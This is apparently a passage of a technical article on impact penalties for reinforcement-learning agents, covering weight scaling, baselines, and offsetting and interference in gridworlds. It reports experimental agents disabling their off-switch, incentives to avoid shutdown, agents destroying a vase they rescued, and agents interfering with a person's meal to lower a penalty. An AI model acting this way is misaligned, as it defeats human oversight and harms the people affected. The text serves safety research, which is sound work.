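The version that Krakovna and colleagues designed to catch delayed effects has the same upper limit, because its weights on the steps of the simulated future add up to 1.

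In the gridworlds used by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned 50 for reaching the goal or saving the vase. A weight of 10 would have limited the penalty for a single step to 10, leaving the agent 40 ahead even if that step had made every other state unreachable. The researchers avoided this problem by trying eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment and keeping the one that did best on a hidden score for safe and successful behaviour. Designers outside a gridworld usually lack such a score.

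AUP has a similar ceiling on the penalty for losses when the scaling term is the agent's total prospects after doing nothing. If the auxiliary rewards are never negative, those prospects cannot fall below zero, so the total loss cannot exceed the scaling term and the penalty for it cannot exceed λ. Suppose a designer raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 5 and left λ at 0.67. An agent could then lose all its prospects for the auxiliary goals in one step, incur a penalty of 0.67, and still earn a large net reward by reaching the goal. The penalty for gains in ability has no such ceiling, because the agent's prospects after doing nothing may be very small, as they are just before a shutdown.

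Capping the penalty lets designers use one weight for features with very different numerical ranges. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen features of their environment without disturbing the others. The method divides the weight λ on each feature by the largest possible change in that feature, so each feature's penalty lies between 0 and λ. It combines these penalties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so completely altering four features gives a total penalty of 2λ, only twice the penalty for one. When the reward for a plan exceeds the maximum penalty, further damage no longer affects the agent's choice.

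### Paying once or paying at every step

A ceiling on each step still leaves open how many times the agent pays for the same loss. As with the chair that the robot moved, it pays once under the previous-step baseline but can pay at every step under a baseline fixed at the start. If the deviation measure stays at D, the discounted total of these repeated payments is

λD + γλD + γ²λD + … = λD / (1 − γ)

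For relative reachability, D is at most 1, so the total penalty is at most λ/(1 − γ). This limit is 100λ at γ = 0.99 and 250λ at γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used.

The one-off penalty can be small by comparison. If the world changes only through the agent's actions, those actions have predictable results, and a state counts as reachable however many steps it takes, then the agent can lose each state only once, because a state it could get back to was never lost. Its lifetime penalties therefore add up to at most λ. At λ = 2 and γ = 0.99, a destructive plan that earns 0.03 more per step than a harmless one earns 3 more in total, which exceeds the maximum total penalty of 2.

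Whether repeating the penalty helps depends on whether the reward also repeats. The following table gives the drain robot's scores at λ = 2 and γ = 0.99, using the original impacts.

| Reward | Penalty | Careful | Drastic | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Once | 6 − 2 = 4 | 12 − 26 = −14 | Careful |
| Every step | Once | 600 − 2 = 598 | 1,200 − 26 = 1,174 | Drastic |
| Once | Every step | 6 − 200 = −194 | 12 − 2,600 = −2,588 | Idle |
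| Every step | Every step | 600 − 200 = 400 | 1,200 − 2,600 = −1,400 | Careful |

When both repeat, the factor of 100 multiplies every term and drops out of the comparison. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) relies on the same cancellation. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays in it and loses C at every step afterwards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the unsafe state is at most ten steps ahead. At γ = 0.99, a C of about 0.11 is enough to make the best possible return from entering the unsafe state lower than the worst possible return from staying safe. If the agent lost C only once, C would have to be about 10.6.

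Matching the penalty to the reward this way makes λ independent of how long the agent operates. But it requires a baseline fixed at the start, which can reward the agent for blocking other people's changes or undoing its own work.

### Weights that follow the size of the reward

A recent theorem about language models makes the link between reward and weight explicit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, trained a model to give helpful answers while limiting harmful ones. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. The penalty here applies to harmfulness instead of impact, and only to the part above a threshold:

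score = average reward − λ × max(average harm − threshold, 0)

Suppose that no reward is larger than R_max in either direction. The theorem states that the best-scoring policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε if

λ ≥ R_max / ε

This is because a policy that exceeds the threshold by more than ε incurs a penalty of more than λε, which is at least R_max, so it scores below zero. A policy that stays within the threshold pays no penalty and scores at least zero, so the first policy can't be the best. This assumes that the safe policy's reward isn't negative. If it could be as low as −R_max, the two policies' rewards could differ by 2R_max, and λ would have to be twice as large for the same argument to work.

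The same argument applies to an impact penalty if there is an idle plan with no reward and no impact. For the drain robot, R_max is 12, so a weight of 12/5 = 2.4 guarantees that the best plan has an impact of at most 5. If the rewards grow fivefold, the same guarantee needs a weight of 12. Tightening the guarantee can also rule out plans that satisfy it. Guaranteeing an impact below 2 would take a weight above 6, at which the robot does nothing, even though the careful plan's impact is only 1.

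In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a fixed weight by trial rather than using R_max to set it. At λ = 30, their harm model placed every answer in the safe region, including answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. But many answers became much less helpful. With λ between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks became safe. The smaller weights also varied during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight's size.

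In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) trained an agent to spread its visits as widely as possible over a small grid while avoiding four holes. They kept the objective the same but reduced how much each hole counted towards the constraint, from 50 to 2. They then needed larger weights for similar results, and raised the range they tested from 0.0005–0.01 to 0.013–0.25. They conclude that the weight should depend on the relative scales of the objective and the constraint.

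The experiment supports the direction of the effect better than any exact rule. The weights rose 25-fold, matching the 25-fold cut in cost, but the penalty was proportional to the square of the excess cost, so the cut shrank the penalty by a factor of about 625. Wolf and colleagues also compared ranges of weights and did not look for the smallest weight that would work.

They found that too large a weight mainly slowed training. Raising it from 0.005 to 100 increased the time to convergence from 2,200 to 10,000 rounds, but the final behaviour barely changed once the weight was large enough to keep the agent safe. Their agent received no penalty while it stayed within the limit, so a large weight gave it no reason to stop exploring. An impact penalty usually applies from the first unit of impact, which makes too large a weight a bigger problem.

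### Raising the weight

The most direct remedy is to raise λ in proportion to the reward. This restores every choice exactly if the designer knows how much the reward has grown. That is realistic for a change of units, but much less so for an opportunity nobody foresaw. Setting λ high enough for the largest conceivable reward makes the agent too cautious when rewards are ordinary. To be safe at k = 20, the drain robot needs a weight above 10, and at that weight it won't work on an ordinary drain. Adjusting λ automatically during use might help, but it introduces new errors.

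Training can also fail before the weight gets that high. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project to train therapy chatbots, compared four weights on a penalty for unsafe replies. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 at λ = 0.1. Weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early on, which destabilised training and discouraged the model from trying different replies. *RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case by removing the reward for completing the task and leaving only the penalty. Task success fell to zero in every run.

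*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets out a formula from earlier work that links the weight to the reward directly. The penalty in this case is on departing from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that serves as the standard of comparison. The weight is

λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the reward the designer specified and r is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. With σ = 10 and r = 0.8, λ is 6. If every reward becomes five times larger, σ rises to 50 and λ to 30. But a large reward that the reference policy never earns doesn't enter σ, so the formula would not raise the weight in response to a newly available drastic plan.

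The penalty partly offsets this because it has no upper limit. It is the square root of the χ² divergence, a measure of how differently two policies distribute their time. If the new policy spends all its time in a situation where the reference policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time, the square root is about 100. If the reference policy spends one millionth of its time there, it is about 1,000. The more common KL divergence would be about 9 in the first case and 14 in the second. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which introduced the method, found that results with the χ² version also tended to depend less on the exact weight. The drawback is that the method penalises any unfamiliar behaviour, including a harmless and better way of doing the job.

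### Limiting the value of task reward

A designer can instead cap the task reward. At k = 5, a cap of 30 gives the careful and drastic plans the same reward, and at λ = 2 they score 28 and 4 after the penalty. The cap has to apply to the total, because a plan that earns a modest amount each day can still accumulate a very large reward. But capping the total also limits how much work the robot has reason to do. If each drain earns 6, the robot reaches 30 after five drains and leaves the sixth blocked, because clearing it would earn nothing and add 2 to the penalty.

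A gentler version gives each extra unit of reward less value than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes such a curve for a different purpose, to shape how AIs value money and computing power for themselves. Wealth w has value 1 − e^(−αw), which never exceeds 1, and a larger α makes extra wealth lose value faster. At α = 0.01 per dollar, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Forethought argues that people could therefore pay even a misaligned AI not to rebel.

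To adapt the curve to the drain robot, suppose the designer replaces each plan's task reward with

10 × (1 − e^(−0.1 × task reward))

This leaves small rewards almost unchanged and keeps large ones from exceeding 10. At k = 1, the careful plan's reward of 6 becomes 4.5 and the drastic plan's 12 becomes 7.0. At k = 5, their rewards of 30 and 60 become 9.5 and almost 10. With λ = 2, the careful plan then scores 7.5 and the drastic plan about −16, and the drastic plan can't score higher than the careful one however much further the rewards grow.

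The curve also leaves useful work undone. If the robot's total reward follows the curve, the first drain adds 4.5, the second 2.5 and the third 1.4. The penalty is 2 per drain, so the robot stops after two. Without the curve, it would have gained 4 from every drain after subtracting the penalty.

Forethought answers a similar worry by arguing that diminishing value need not reduce an AI's motivation, because the value curve describes only how the AI chooses between gambles. Being richer shrinks all the differences in value by the same factor, which leaves those choices unchanged. This argument does not apply to a penalised reward, because the designer subtracts λ times the impact after applying the curve. The differences in value therefore shrink while the penalty stays the same size.

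Making the curve too steep causes another problem. Forethought warns that an excessively risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. In the drain example, a very steep curve would give a half-cleared drain nearly the same value as a clear one, so the robot would clear only half the drain to reduce its penalty.

The designer could restart the curve for each drain, so that the third is worth as much as the first, but the total reward would then have no limit again. If one excavation serves the whole street, it scores higher than careful work once there are six drains, compared with four when there was no curve.

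## When does a penalty reward undoing or blocking changes?

A penalty applied at every step can grow along with a reward earned at every step, but only if its baseline is fixed at the start. The penalty then falls whenever the world moves closer to that baseline, whether or not anyone wants it to. If the baseline contains a broken vase, the agent can lower its penalty by breaking a vase it has just saved (offsetting). It can also lower the penalty by keeping a meal from the person about to eat it, if the meal is uneaten in the baseline (interference).

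### Rescuing a vase and putting it back

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and should then stand still for the rest of the 20-step episode. If the penalty measures change against a baseline in which the agent never acts, the agent puts the vase back on the belt instead.

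If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so from that point on the baseline contains a broken vase and a whole one counts as a deviation. The agent collects the reward once, when the vase leaves the belt, and keeps it whatever happens afterwards. The penalty continues while the vase is whole, so the agent can end it by breaking the vase, without losing any reward. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, also called this "overcompensation" and attributed it to penalties that treat saving a vase and breaking one as equally large changes.

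Suppose that the rescued vase counts as a deviation of 0.1 at each step, that γ is 0.9, and that putting the vase back costs the agent 0.5 in effort and ends the deviation at once. From the step after the rescue, leaving the vase safe costs

0.1λ + 0.9 × 0.1λ + 0.81 × 0.1λ + … = 0.1λ / (1 − 0.9) = λ

Offsetting therefore gives the agent a higher return once λ exceeds 0.5. In general, the threshold is c(1 − γ)/D, where D is the deviation and c is the reward lost to the effort of offsetting. At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to 0.05, so an agent that discounts later steps less begins to offset at a much lower λ.

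The size of the reward doesn't affect this threshold, because the agent collects the reward either way, but it does affect whether the agent rescues the vase at all. The following scores assume a reward of 2 for the rescue and include the penalty of 0.1λ for the rescue step.

| Plan | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue it and keep it safe | 1.6 | 1 | −1 | −14 |
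| Rescue it and put it back | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.25 | −0.05 |

At any weight λ between 0.5 and 15.5, the agent rescues the vase and then destroys it. A designer who starts with a very large λ and lowers it until the agent does something will first see this offsetting behaviour, at about 15.5. To get the behaviour they wanted, they would have to keep lowering λ to about 0.5, a thirtieth of that value.

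Raising λ in proportion to the task reward, the usual remedy when that reward grows, makes this worse. Suppose the vase is more valuable, so the reward for rescuing it rises from 2 to 10, and the designer raises λ from 0.4 to 2. Keeping the vase safe now scores 8 and putting it back scores 9.35, so an agent that used to keep the vase safe starts offsetting. It switches because λ rose while the effort cost of putting the vase back stayed at 0.5. If the change had been one of units, the effort cost would also have grown fivefold, to 2.5, and the agent would still have kept the vase safe.

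The agent lost no reward by moving around the gridworld, so any positive weight could make offsetting worthwhile. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each penalty, but several penalties still scored 0 in the vase level, where 0 means the agent showed the offsetting behaviour and 1 means it showed the desired behaviour.

### Taking a dish from a diner

In the companion level, the same kind of belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when the dish arrives at the end. The agent must reach a goal square elsewhere, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

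When the baseline is the starting state, the current state is compared with one in which the sushi is still there. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and is penalized as if it had eaten the sushi itself. The agent can keep those states within reach by taking the dish off the belt. The arithmetic is the same as for the vase. If an eaten dish adds 0.1 to the deviation at every step and removing the dish lowers the agent's reward by 0.5, the agent gets more reward by interfering once λ exceeds 0.5. Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes this incentive, because the person eats the sushi in that baseline too.

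Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that examples of interference came well before a definition of it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) introduced the definition, which sets the task reward to zero and leaves only the penalty or bonus that discourages side effects. With no task to do, the agent has no good reason to depart from the default course of action. If some other behaviour still scores better than the default, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

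Environments with more natural change give an agent more to interfere with. SafeLife, a set of test levels described in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die on their own. Some levels also contain "spawners" that create new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a starting-state baseline counts all this change as a side effect, which would give an agent a reason to clear away new growth.

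### Which penalties fail in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline state), relative reachability, and the attainable-utility measure behind AUP. They also varied whether the measure discounted states that take more steps to reach, and whether it counted only losses or all changes.

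No penalty offset with the previous-step or starting-state baseline, and none interfered with either inaction baseline. The failures came from particular pairings:

| Deviation measure | Offsets, with inaction from the start? | Interferes, with the starting state? | Disables its off-switch, with inaction from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes | No | No |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No | No | No |
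| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Yes | Yes | No |

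Discounting can make a measure that counts only losses penalise saving a vase. In the baseline the vase is already broken, so a broken-vase state is 0 steps away and has a reachability of 1. After rescuing the vase, the agent would have to put it back and wait for it to fall to reach that state. If that takes five steps, the reachability at the researchers' discount factor of 0.99 is about 0.95, and the measure records a loss of about 0.05. Without discounting, the number of steps doesn't matter. The agent can still reach every broken-vase state, so there is no loss to offset. But if the undiscounted measure also counts gains, it penalises the rescue for making whole-vase states reachable that can never be reached from the baseline, and the agent offsets the rescue.

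With inaction from the start as the baseline, undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses therefore appears to avoid offsetting, but it fails the off-switch test in the last column. In that test, Turner and colleagues' off-switch level, the agent disabled the switch under the losses-only versions of both relative reachability and attainable utility. Under the versions that count all changes, it left the switch alone but offset. No version of either measure passed both tests with this baseline. Undiscounted unreachability did, but it also let the agent push a box irretrievably into a corner under every baseline.

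The unreachability penalty doesn't lead the agent to take the dish in the sushi level, but this is partly an accident. Krakovna explained on AXRP that the agent can't restore the starting arrangement whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choice. In an earlier version of the test, which Krakovna described in 2018, an agent rewarded for keeping the starting state reachable did take the dish.

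An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase level and 0.8 in the sushi level, so the penalties caused the bad behaviour in both. Turner and colleagues found the same in their own version of the tests, where an ordinary learning agent left the rescued vase alone and didn't block a pallet on its way to a person.

Their study gives cleaner evidence about the cause because it changed one feature of AUP at a time. Standard AUP, whose baseline is inaction from the previous step, passed all five levels when the agent had a model of its environment. With inaction from the start as the baseline, it failed only the vase level. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled its off-switch. When AUP kept its standard baseline but counted only losses, it failed only the off-switch level. Relative reachability with inaction from the start failed both the vase and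 off-switch levels. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as AUP does.

The two studies disagree about the off-switch. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent left it alone under every penalty with the starting-state baseline, whereas in the other study the agent disabled it under the starting-state version of AUP. Their results on offsetting and interference match.

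### Leaving the door open

Under the previous-step baseline, doing nothing after the rescue means leaving the vase where it is, so the agent has no continuing penalty to avoid. This made it the standard choice, but it also removes the incentive to undo anything, including things the agent ought to undo.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in the future-task paper with an agent that has to go to a shop. To leave the house, it must open the door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door behind it. Closing the door is also offsetting, since it reverses the agent's own earlier action.

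Suppose that reaching the shop gives a reward of 20, breaking the vase has an impact of 5, λ is 2, and closing the door reduces the reward by 0.5. The previous-step penalty simulates a future in which the agent opens the door and then does nothing, so the vase breaks and the agent loses 10 for opening the door. It loses this 10 whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking away adds no penalty. The agent scores 10 if it leaves the door open and 9.5 if it closes it.

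If the measure also counts gains, closing the door scores even lower, at −0.5, because saving a vase that would otherwise break counts as another change with an impact of 5. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline. Penalizing a broken vase only once, to keep the sums simple, gives a score of 10 for leaving the door open and 19.5 for closing it.

An impact penalty can also discourage an agent from preventing serious harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent driving a car on a straight road. The agent accelerates towards its destination, and the car keeps its speed if the agent then does nothing. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The simulated future after accelerating includes hitting the pedestrian, so the agent receives the penalty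 for the collision when it accelerates. By the time the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so driving on adds no further penalty and stopping would probably add one.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong observed that this makes the previous-step penalty inconsistent over time. Before it accelerates, the agent treats the collision as a cost to weigh against the journey, but a few seconds later it treats the same collision as normal. Another commenter suggested comparing each outcome with the present state of the world, in which the pedestrian is alive. TurnTrout replied that an agent that is already on would then have a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because being switched off would be a large change from the present. TurnTrout instead proposed training a simple policy that behaves as a sensible agent normally would, and using that policy as the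 default in place of doing nothing.

Krakovna's position on offsetting changed over this period. The relative reachability paper listed it among the bad behaviours that any usable penalty must avoid. The future-task paper and the post recommend inaction from the start as the baseline, which allows offsetting, and look for other ways to stop the harmful kind. They count offsetting as harmful when it undoes an effect that is part of the task. In the conveyor-belt level, the agent's task is to keep the vase from breaking, so it shouldn't undo the rescue. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo it. The penalty contains no information about which effects belong to the task, so neither baseline can treat the two cases differently.

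### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Side effects matter partly because somebody may later want the agent to do another job in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. The future-task proposal by Krakovna and colleagues therefore gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete a later task, which is to reach a state drawn at random from all those it might be told to reach. If the agent would need n steps to reach that state, the bonus is γⁿ times a constant that sets how much future tasks matter compared with the present one. Losing a bonus affects the agent's choices in the same way as a penalty.

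On its own, this bonus encourages the agent to interfere. The paper proves this with an example world that has two states, A and B. Left alone, the world moves from A to B and can never go back, but the agent can hold it in A and still reach B later. Holding it in A gives the agent more reward unless tasks in B are much more likely than tasks in A, at least a hundred times as likely when γ = 0.99.

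To remove the incentive, the researchers add an imaginary second agent that does nothing from the start and then sets out for the same goal as the real one. If the second agent needs n′ steps, the bonus becomes

γ^max(n, n′)

so the real agent is paid according to whichever of the two is slower. If a diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent can never reach a goal that involves the sushi, and the bonus for that goal is zero whether or not the real agent saves the dish. The proof that this prevents interference is short. The larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no behaviour can earn a larger bonus than doing nothing does. In a world without chance events, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability measured against inaction from the start.

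In the sushi level, agents with the basic bonus interfered once per episode on average, and agents with the corrected bonus never did. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, agents interfered 0.64 times per episode without the correction and 0.05 times with it. The network was less reliable than the exact calculation at preventing side effects. In the largest level, where the exact calculation ran out of memory, agents using the network averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

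The proof does not cover worlds with chance events. Suppose that one time in ten a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone when that happens and avoid breaking the vase the other nine times. A baseline that averages over all ten can't produce both behaviors, so the penalty has to compare the outcome with a world in which the agent does nothing and chance turns out the same way. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but the paper offers no method for doing this outside a simulator. In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley avoid choosing a single baseline state by comparing two collections of 1,000 states, one sampled after the agent has acted and one from a run in which it did nothing. They use this only to grade agents, partly because it takes so much computation.

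### Paying for a task that stays done

The future-task method still allows offsetting because it measures from the start, and none of the levels in the paper tested for it. Krakovna and colleagues propose to prevent harmful offsetting through the task reward. The designer rewards the agent for every step at which the vase is whole, rather than once for taking it off the belt. They consider this reasonable to ask of the designer, because specifying a task includes saying what counts as finishing it.

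In the worked example, a weight of 2 makes the penalty for the rescued vase 0.2 per step. A reward of slightly more than 0.15 per step is enough to stop the agent putting the vase back, partly because doing so takes effort. But that effort doesn't grow with the weight. If the designer starts with a reward of 0.16 and multiplies both it and the weight by five, keeping the vase safe is worth (0.8 − 1)/0.1 = −2 and putting it back −0.5, so the agent offsets again. A reward of at least 0.2 per step covers the whole penalty, so the agent still won't put the vase back after the designer multiplies both by the same factor. The agent earns nothing extra for an open door, so it still has a reason to close it.

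Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that a finished task can have harmful consequences, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it accept those consequences. This matters less when the agent can finish the task in several ways, because every finished state earns the same reward and the penalty still makes the least disruptive one the best choice. The objection is stronger when the agent could prevent the harm only by undoing the task.

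They also point out that many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that sorts parcels, for example, earns its reward a little at a time. Their remaining objection is that an agent rewarded at every step while the job stays done loses future reward if it is switched off. In the vase example, 0.2 per step is worth 2 in total at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. An agent that has already received a single reward for finishing loses nothing when it is shut down. An incentive to avoid shutdown is a serious drawback in a safety measure, although its size depends on whether the deviation measure also penalises the agent for avoiding shutdown.

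Vika suggests another approach for cases where such a reward isn't practical. The designer still uses inaction from the start as the baseline, but restarts it whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the new baseline is a world in which the vase is already off the belt, so keeping it there incurs no penalty. The agent on its way to the shop hasn't earned a reward when it steps outside, so its baseline still contains a closed door and a whole vase. This handles both examples, but only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the designer also gives small rewards for progress, as is common in training, each one restarts the baseline, and the method becomes closer to the previous-step baseline.

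Lindner and colleagues prefer to identify the effects of the task directly. They suggest drawing a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and finding the state that completes the task. Anything this state causes is a consequence of the task, so the agent should leave it alone, but it may reverse the other effects of its actions. The vase stays whole because it is off the belt, so the agent must not break it. The open door is not a result of being at the shop, so the agent may close it. The approach needs an accurate causal graph and a task with a definite goal. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to other tasks, and in 2021 they considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

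### Later proposals

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a sequence of actions over a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing for that period. A robot fetching groceries would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but no reason to reverse something it did last year. They think old changes are more dangerous to undo, because people may have made decisions that rely on them. A short period also weakens the incentive to put the vase back. If the rescued vase counts for only three more steps in the worked example, offsetting saves 0.271λ instead of λ, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 1.8. However, the penalty doesn't count damage that appears after the period ends.

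Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, change how the penalty accumulates. Let d be the distance from the baseline at each step. In Naiff and Goel's summary, the agent pays for the change in this distance,

γ × d(next state) − d(current state)

When we discount these payments and add them up, every distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the agent starts at the baseline and the episode lasts T steps, the total is γᵀ × d(final state). Griffin and colleagues prove that the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, and report that it prevented side effects in gridworlds while still letting agents complete their tasks.

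An agent with this penalty can open a door and close it again without being penalised. But if the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent can still gain by putting the vase back before the end. In the worked example, doing so on the last step is worthwhile when λ exceeds 0.5/(0.9 × 0.1), or about 5.6. This threshold is eleven times higher than before because the agent is penalised for the whole vase once instead of at every step. The weight can therefore be larger before the fault appears, but the fault remains.

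The previous-step baseline is still used despite the door example. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) trains agents to avoid side effects by imagining the consequences of an action before taking it. It uses this baseline for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019: the agent is penalized only once for each action and is not penalized for doing nothing.

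## What happens when the measure overlooks or misprices some effects?

Even with the right baseline, the deviation measure has to turn the agent's effects into a number. If the measure leaves out an effect or gives it the wrong size, the agent may be able to lower its penalty by doing more harm. The agent may also stop working on its task because the measure scores harmless actions as too disruptive.

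### Harmless and toxic waste

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward proportional to the production rate. It can choose among reactions that produce different waste. The designers penalise the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running. Some waste, such as oxygen, is harmless and some is toxic, but the measure counts every tonne the same.

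Suppose two reactions each earn 10, but one releases 6 tonnes of oxygen and the other releases 2 tonnes of poison. With a penalty of λ per tonne released, they score 10 − 6λ and 10 − 2λ. The poisonous reaction scores higher at every positive λ, and above 5 the agent shuts the plant down. No λ makes the agent choose the oxygen reaction, because λ multiplies both tonnages and can't change which is smaller.

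The penalty can even cause the poisoning. If the oxygen reaction earned 12, an agent with no penalty would choose it, but an agent with λ above 0.5 would choose the poisonous reaction. A designer who raised the weight that far as a precaution would make the outcome worse.

Designers can correct this by counting poison more heavily. If each tonne counts as 20, the poisonous reaction has an impact of 40, and with equal rewards of 10 the oxygen reaction scores highest at any penalty weight below about 1.67. Lindner and colleagues note that AUP allows something like this, because designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they value. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

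With either approach, somebody still has to judge which effects matter, which is some of the work an impact penalty was meant to save. In the chemical plant, the designers don't know all the possible reactions, so the agent may find one whose waste they never assigned a penalty to. They would also have to recognise good effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers how to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. A penalty on all change would discourage the agent from capturing it.

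A measure can also miss a loss when a gain offsets it. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a fall in empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that destroyed one object and replaced it with another could have as much control as before, so it would receive no penalty for the destruction. The version of relative reachability that counts only losses avoids this because newly reachable states can't offset lost ones.

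### When further damage costs almost nothing

Under the unreachability measure, an agent that has broken an egg to make an omelette can break every vase in the kitchen without any extra penalty, because the measure is already at its maximum.

Relative reachability distinguishes large losses from small ones, and in Krakovna and colleagues' tests it kept the agent from pushing the box into a corner. But by its definition, the penalty for each further loss can shrink quickly. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either whole or broken, for a total of 1,024 arrangements. At γ = 1, a robot that has broken nothing can reach all of them. Breaking one vase puts half of the arrangements out of reach, for an impact of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the impact to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. Breaking all ten gives 0.999, about twice the impact of breaking one.

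A penalty that protects one vase can therefore fail to protect ten. Suppose the robot gains 0.2 in reward for each vase it breaks, λ is 1, and the penalty counts each loss once. Breaking one vase scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the robot wouldn't break a single vase on its own. Breaking all ten scores 2 − 0.999, or about 1, so the robot breaks them all if ten are in its way.

Irreversible changes that the task requires also reduce how much later damage adds to the measure. If the robot has to make three of them, each as independent of the vases as the vases are of one another, the first vase it breaks afterwards adds only 0.0625 instead of 0.5.

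AUP's scaling term counteracts this because it divides each change by what the agent could achieve if it did nothing at that moment. An action that halves the agent's prospects for every auxiliary goal gives a ratio of 0.5 whether those prospects were large or small, but the scaling no longer helps once no prospects remain.

### Measures that react to everything

If the penalty counts every change the agent causes in next month's weather, the agent will do nothing unless the penalty's weight is very small. If the measure also has a maximum, these incidental changes bring even normal work close to it, so a disaster scores only slightly higher.

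Suppose the maximum measured impact is 1. A useful plan earns a reward of 1 and has a measured impact of 0.9, nearly all of it from incidental changes. A destructive plan earns 1.2 and has a measured impact of 1. The agent idles at any weight above 1.2. Below 1.2 it chooses the destructive plan, which beats the useful one at every weight below 0.2/0.1 = 2, so no weight makes the useful plan score best.

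Lindner and colleagues argue that this problem grows as agents get better at prediction. An agent with a powerful physics model can trace many more consequences of a single step, and each one may add to the penalty. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor fix, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

Designers could describe the world more coarsely. An agent that forecasts sales, for example, can work with groups of customers instead of modelling each one. But a change in the weather still shows up in a coarse description, and an advanced system might build a finer description of its own to improve its predictions.

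An impact measure could also compare probabilities instead of single courses of events, an idea Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein. A robot that crosses a room may change which days next month are rainy, but it hardly changes the probability of rain on any one day, because countless other disturbances also affect the weather. Steering a hurricane into a city, however, greatly raises the probability of damage there. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this idea.

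To catch delayed effects, AUP simulates what happens if the agent acts and then does nothing, which can make an action look worse than it is. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing after jumping can't prepare to land, so the penalty for a safe jump may include the damage from a fall. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

### What the auxiliary goals leave out

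AUP penalises an action only if it changes how well the agent could achieve some auxiliary goal. In their gridworld paper, Turner and colleagues describe training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment. If those three tasks were its auxiliary goals, the robot would be penalised for altering vases, making messes and interfering with the equipment. But if it poured solvent into a river without affecting any of the three tasks, the penalty would be zero at any λ.

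Adding more goals widens the measure's coverage but can reduce each goal's effect on the penalty. Suppose thirty goals have equal prospects and an action eliminates the prospects for one of them. The ratio is then 1/30, and at the default λ of 0.67 the penalty is only about 0.02. Random goals work better when most harmful actions affect many of them at once, which Turner and colleagues believe is the case.

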